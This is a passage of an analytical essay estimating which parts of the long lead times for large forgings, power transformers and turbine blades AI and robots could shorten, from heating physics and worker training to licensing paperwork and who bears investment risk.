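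Production of reducers is also easier to scale up than production of heavy components. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres but do not need clean rooms, and Chinese companies are already entering the market and investing heavily. The largest reactor forgings, by contrast, require a giant press and years of practice. Epoch AI's estimates are good evidence that robots could become plentiful within a few years of a breakthrough, but they are a poor guide to how soon the supply of forgings would grow.

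## Which parts of the delay AI could shorten

Buyers wait years for a large forging, but heating and cooling the steel takes only a few weeks of that time. Much more of the delay comes from makers deciding whether to expand, building plants and training people to run them. AI that only plans and designs could speed up paperwork and raise output at existing plants. Building new plants much faster, or doing without scarce skilled workers, would probably also require capable robots. Whether makers invest depends mostly on who would bear the losses if demand collapsed.

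The delay has six parts:

| Part of the delay | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Physical process time | solidifying, heating and degassing one very large forging | about six weeks |
| Building and equipping the plant | Hitachi Energy's transformer factory in Virginia | about three years |
| Training skilled workers | assemblers at Virginia Transformer | three months, then learning on the job |
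| Qualification | the main tests on the Flamanville domes | about one year, in a dispute that lasted eleven |
| Design and paperwork | a transformer built to a new design | several months |
| The decision to invest | Hitachi Energy, from the start of the shortage to announcing the Virginia factory | about four years |

Some of these parts overlap, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of their lengths. The queue lasts only as long as capacity lags behind demand, so it is not a seventh part.

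### How long heat takes to cross an ingot

A forge has to heat an ingot all the way through before pressing it. The time depends on the radius of the ingot and on thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly temperature differences even out in a material:

heating time ≈ radius² ÷ thermal diffusivity

A steel ingot with a radius of 1.5 metres and a length of 5 metres weighs about 275 tonnes. Near forging temperature, the thermal diffusivity of steel is about 5.5 millionths of a square metre per second, so heat takes roughly 1.5² ÷ 0.0000055, or 410,000 seconds, to travel from the surface to the centre. That is a little under five days.

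The formula is rough but gives about the right answer for smaller ingots. In *Optimization of Heating Cycles Prior Forging for Large Steel Ingots* (2018), Romano-Acosta, Álvarez-Elcoro and colleagues simulated the heating of three ingots of 17 to 35 tonnes and checked the results against temperatures measured inside the steel. The formula gives 39 hours for the largest ingot. In the study, the centre of that ingot finished changing crystal structure after about 35 hours and reached forging temperature roughly 15 hours later.

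If a very large forging needs five heatings of five days each, heating takes 25 days. This is a high estimate, because the steel is still hot when it goes back into the furnace between pressings. Adding four days for the ingot to solidify and 300 hours to drive out hydrogen brings the total to about six weeks. Japan Steel Works took 11 months to finish the nozzle shell described in *High intensity forging for nuclear applications*. These steps would account for about an eighth of that time, and about 3 per cent of a 42-month wait for a reactor vessel.

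Later heat treatments add less time because the steel is thinner by then. The Japan Times' *Maker of largest ingots has market lock* (2008) describes tubes with walls 30 centimetres thick. Heat enters from both sides, so it travels only 15 centimetres, which takes about an hour. Forges heat the steel slowly, though, and hold it at temperature for longer than that.

A forge can't just turn up the furnace, because if the surface gets much hotter than the centre, the difference in expansion can crack the ingot from inside. Even experienced companies can find cracks hard to explain. New Equipment Digest's *Heat Transfer Analysis Cracks Ingot Mystery* reports that when a batch of ingots cracked at Pilsen Steel in the Czech Republic, the company hired outside researchers to find out whether heating or forging had caused the cracks.

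Better planning can still save some time. Romano-Acosta and colleagues designed schedules that held the furnace at 870 °C for longer, so that the ingot's centre could catch up with its surface, and skipped a later pause. In simulation, this cut heating time by 25 to 27 per cent without raising the peak stress, though the forge had not tried the new schedules. This would save about six days out of 25 days of heating. The increase in output could be more useful, since a furnace that takes about a quarter less time per ingot can heat about a third more ingots.

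Changing the shape of the ingot would save more time. Sheffield Forgemasters has experimented with hollow ingots, according to World Nuclear News' *Forgemasters trials hollow ingot casting*. By the same formula, a hollow ingot with a wall one metre thick would heat through in about 13 hours if hot gas could reach both sides. Hollow ingots would help with rings but not with domes.

### Getting more from factories and building new ones

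Engineers can greatly increase the output of an existing plant without modern AI, as GE did during the turbine boom around 2000. AI could probably find such improvements sooner, but a plant eventually runs out of easy ones.

Siemens says AI, robots and digital models have raised productivity by 69 per cent at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The figure comes from internal testing, according to Machine Design's *Factory Tour*. A similar increase in transformer output would have more than covered the American shortage of 2025, when demand was 39 per cent above supply. But such an increase would be much harder to achieve in a factory that often builds only one or two transformers of each design.

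Robots have begun to do some of the work of building transformers. HD Hyundai Electric uses a machine to stack core steel automatically at its factory in Ulsan, South Korea. In November 2023 an executive there told The Asia Business Daily that an order normally took about 10 months and that a full order book had extended this to 14. Stacking a core takes only days, so automating it can barely shorten those 10 months, though it frees workers for other tasks. *Automatic core manufacturing*, in Transformers Magazine, describes another stacking robot, which handles cores for transformers of up to 2.5 MVA, while a transformer counts as large from 100 MVA.

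Winding is harder to automate. *How a transformer shortage threatens the grid* (Behr, 2022) describes a visit to Virginia Transformer, where computers controlled the machines that cut the core steel, but workers still placed spacers between the wires by hand and tied the wiring with nylon string. The organisers of the trade fair CWIEME Berlin say that cameras and AI can now check the alignment of windings as workers build them, but they give no measured saving.

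Turbine makers are also investing in automation. In May 2026 GE Vernova agreed to buy Robotech, a Canadian company of about 35 people that designs and installs robot systems, and plans to use its technology across its factories. GE Vernova has not said how much time it expects the technology to save.

New factory buildings still take years. Siemens Energy has made transformers in Nuremberg since 1912, but the factory extension for which it laid the foundation stone in September 2025 will not be ready until 2028, according to Modern Power Systems' *Siemens invests heavily in transformer factory extension*. The extension will cost about €220 million and raise capacity by half. Hitachi's Virginia plant will finish construction in 2028 and ship its first transformers in 2029, according to RTO Insider's *Transform the physical energy system to unleash its digital transition*.

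Planning software could help builders order materials on time and avoid redesigning a plant halfway through, as happened in Sheffield. Robots that could do construction work would save more time, because they could work through the night. But a transformer factory may wait two to four years for its own specialised machinery. For plants to open in months, robots would also have to speed up production at the companies that make winding machines, furnaces and presses.

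### Training winders and forge crews

Teaching people to wind a large transformer takes much longer than recruiting them. New assemblers at Virginia Transformer get a three-month introduction, and after that "it's still learn, learn, learn", a quality supervisor told Behr. The company put up signs in shops and offered lifts to work, and in one summer it recruited 20 workers, aged 18 to 71, for a new line making electric vehicle charging stations.

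The same is true of a forge. According to The Japan Times, the Muroran crews still used knowledge that Japan Steel Works had gained from making 18-inch gun barrels for the Second World War battleship Yamato. China First Heavy Industries needed more than seven years to go from a working press to a finished AP1000 vessel, which suggests how long a company can take to acquire such knowledge. Individual workers may learn faster, but a crew has few chances to practise because each large forging takes months and a forge makes only a few a year.

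If people can learn only from experienced workers, training limits how fast an industry can grow. Suppose it takes three years to train a winder and each skilled winder can teach one newcomer at a time. The skilled workforce can at most double every three years, however many people apply. If AI coaching let each winder teach three people at once, the workforce could quadruple in the same time, which would keep up with an economy that doubles every year and a half.

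AI might also help people learn by pointing out mistakes sooner. A winder who misplaces a turn may not find out until the transformer fails its final tests, and by then may have repeated the mistake on other coils. A camera system that detected the mistake immediately would give the winder a better chance to learn from it. Simulated forging could let crews practice without risking a real ingot.

The evidence that software shortens training is thin. In Alabama, where Hyundai has a transformer plant, the state worked with a developer of virtual-reality software that lets job applicants practise the work. But Ed Castile, the state official in charge of workforce programmes, told Behr in 2022 that the best training still came from people already doing the job. Today's AI could be much better at teaching than that software.

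Without such help, makers expand mostly by hiring. GE Aerospace, a jet-engine company that was once part of GE, raised output at its blade factory in Greenville between 2024 and 2025. The company says it expanded the workforce there by 35 per cent and added more than 150 machines and other equipment. Its experience suggests that a maker with space in an existing plant can grow within a year or two if it can find and train enough people.

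Capable robots would remove most of this limit, because a company could copy what one robot had learned to all the others. The first robot would still have to learn the work, partly from people who can't fully explain what they do. It could probably learn winding fairly quickly, since a factory can scrap a practice coil at little cost. Forging would take longer to learn if the robot needed to practise on real ingots of several hundred tonnes.

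### Printed blades and the tests they still need

A 3D printer builds a part in thin layers, so the maker does not need a mould or a large forging. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Siemens printed a large steel blade for a steam turbine by melting wire with an electric arc. Printing took 12 hours, according to Oak Ridge's *Metal steam turbine blade shows cutting-edge potential for critical, large 3D-printed parts*. Siemens says a finished blade takes two weeks, including machining, compared with a wait of seven or eight months for large castings and forgings.

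The comparison overstates printing's advantage, because the wait for a casting includes time in a queue and the two weeks for printing do not. If many buyers switched to printed blades, they might have to queue for printers. The partners were also still testing whether the printed metal was as good as cast or forged metal. The hottest blades in a gas turbine are harder to print, because each has to be a single crystal.

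Foundries can print the moulds and ceramic cores for such blades instead. Companies quoted in 3D Printing Industry's *3DCeram Sinto and Avignon Ceramic partner on ceramic 3D printing* say a printed core can be ready within two weeks, compared with weeks or months for a conventional one. The aerospace company Honeywell says conventional casting of blades for a new engine can take up to two years. *Honeywell 3D Prints Ceramic Molds for Turbine Blades* reports that with printed moulds the company can design, cast and test a blade in seven or eight weeks, and a revised version in about six more. At that rate, its engineers could try about 16 revisions in two years.

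That would greatly help a new foundry, which has to learn from its failures before it can sell blades. It would help an established foundry less, since it already has its tools. Honeywell recommends printing for relatively low volumes, but the shortage is of blades needed in large numbers.

Qualification would still take time, but AI could shorten parts of it by choosing the most useful tests, comparing a factory's records and flagging results that people overlook, such as the high carbon readings at Le Creusot. It could also help inspectors read ultrasonic scans, though the maker would first have to show that the software misses no more flaws than people do. Robots could prepare and test more samples at once. But neither AI nor robots can make steel age faster, so EDF's ageing tests for Flamanville would take just as long unless the regulator accepted a prediction instead.

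### Faster designs and licensing documents

AI has so far saved the most time on work that engineers do at a computer. Each simulation of a gas turbine design used to take Siemens Energy one to seven days, and 2,000 runs took months even on many processors. Siemens (2024), which sells the software, quotes a Siemens Energy manager as saying that AI can do the equivalent in minutes after 6 to 12 hours of training. This should help the company develop new turbines sooner, but it does not help a buyer who has ordered an existing model.

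Transformers often need a new design for each order, so buyers could benefit more directly. In *I help manage one of the world's most constrained supply chains* (2026), Travis Edmonds, a supply chain manager at Hitachi Energy, says that the company's AI tool has more than halved the time it takes to extract technical requirements from customers' documents, but he does not say how many days that saves. When the queue is years long, the factory can do this work while the order waits, so the transformer may not arrive any earlier. Faster design would still help if engineers were the bottleneck, since each could handle more orders.

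Standard designs could save time in the factory too. *Reimagining power transformer design* (2026), a paper for the electricity industry association CIGRE, proposes fitting different transformers into standard frames and tanks. It reports substantially shorter lead times in initial trials, though the approach uses some extra material.

An urgent order can also move much faster than usual. In 2026 Hitachi Energy designed and built two transformers in Poland for an American data centre, each weighing more than 80 tonnes, and flew them to Chicago. Hitachi Energy's *From Europe's factories to the world's digital backbone* (2026) calls the delivery time a record but does not give the number of days. The maker can do this for a few customers, but if the factory is full, others have to wait longer.

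Government laboratories have tested AI on the kinds of documents used in nuclear licensing. In one test, a tool made by Everstar turned an existing safety analysis into parts of an application to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Department of Energy (2026) reports that the tool produced 208 pages in a day, work that would typically take a team four to six weeks. An expert judged the quality good. Everstar was a partner in the test, and its tool did not have to do the safety analysis itself.

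Idaho National Laboratory had less success with an older model, GPT-4o. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026), the model drafted one chapter about a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. Reviewers estimated that starting from the draft would save about half the usual time, but nobody timed them. The draft described boric acid controls and emergency cooling systems that the reactor did not have. It also put the reactor's heat output at 600 megawatts, although the test site could host only 20. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but experts will still have to check their drafts.

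A deadline may save more time than either tool. The United States now allows at most 18 months for licensing a commercial reactor design, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025). This limit is a policy change, though AI may help applicants and regulators meet it. The limit covers reactor designs, so it would not necessarily settle a dispute over a particular forging.

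### Who pays if demand collapses?

Transformer makers may need decades to recover the cost of a factory, but they do not count on a boom lasting that long. McKinney, an industry speaker quoted by the Virginia Economic Development Partnership, expected "a 7- to 10-year cycle", possibly longer. Prabhat Jain, who owns Virginia Transformer, told Behr that makers needed government support "so we don't get the rug pulled from underneath us".

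Hitachi's $457 million factory in Virginia would have to earn about $23 million a year above its running costs to recover that sum over 20 years, leaving out interest. If the market collapsed after eight years, Hitachi would have recovered only 40 per cent of it.

Suppose a company thinks that eight and 20 good years are equally likely. Over the average of 14 years, it would need to earn $33 million a year to break even, about 40 per cent more than if it were sure of 20. So if prices are high enough, it can build without fully believing a forecast. That may be one reason transformer makers are expanding now that their margins have quadrupled. But at $33 million a year, the company would still lose almost $200 million if the market ended after eight years, and a cautious one might not take the risk.

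Customers could take over that risk without AI. They could commit to buying a fixed number of transformers each year, or to paying for the factory's capacity if they no longer needed it. In the example, covering the last 12 years at $23 million a year would cost at most $274 million. Cleanview estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre earns that much in about ten days.

A single data centre company still has little reason to offer such a guarantee, because its competitors could buy the extra transformers too. A slot reservation costs less and moves the company ahead of those competitors. A group of buyers could share the cost of the guarantee, or a government could pay it.

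The right kind of commitment depends on the product. A promise to buy finished parts works well for an experienced transformer maker, which can be fairly sure of producing them. A new forge might spend years failing to make an acceptable vessel, so it would probably need a loan or a guarantee that paid out even if it had nothing to sell. According to World Nuclear News, Sheffield Forgemasters' £140 million press project would have combined a state loan with money from the company and from Westinghouse, a likely customer. The government cancelled the loan in 2010, so makers have reason to want a binding contract before they start building.

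Suppliers would have similar doubts about a forecast of AI-driven demand. Turbine makers saw confident forecasts fail after 2001, and forges did after 2008. AI companies also benefit if suppliers build too much, so their forecasts would be more convincing if they backed them with money. Suppliers might eventually trust AI's own forecasts, but at the start of an unprecedented boom, AI would have no record of predicting one like it.

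Even a maker that believed the forecast might hesitate to build a factory now. If robots could soon build a better one for much less, today's factory might become obsolete long before it had paid for itself, so the owner would want its money back within a few years. To recover $457 million in three years, the Virginia factory would have to earn $152 million a year, almost seven times the annual amount needed to recover it over 20 years. Data centre companies could probably afford the higher prices, but small utilities might have to wait.
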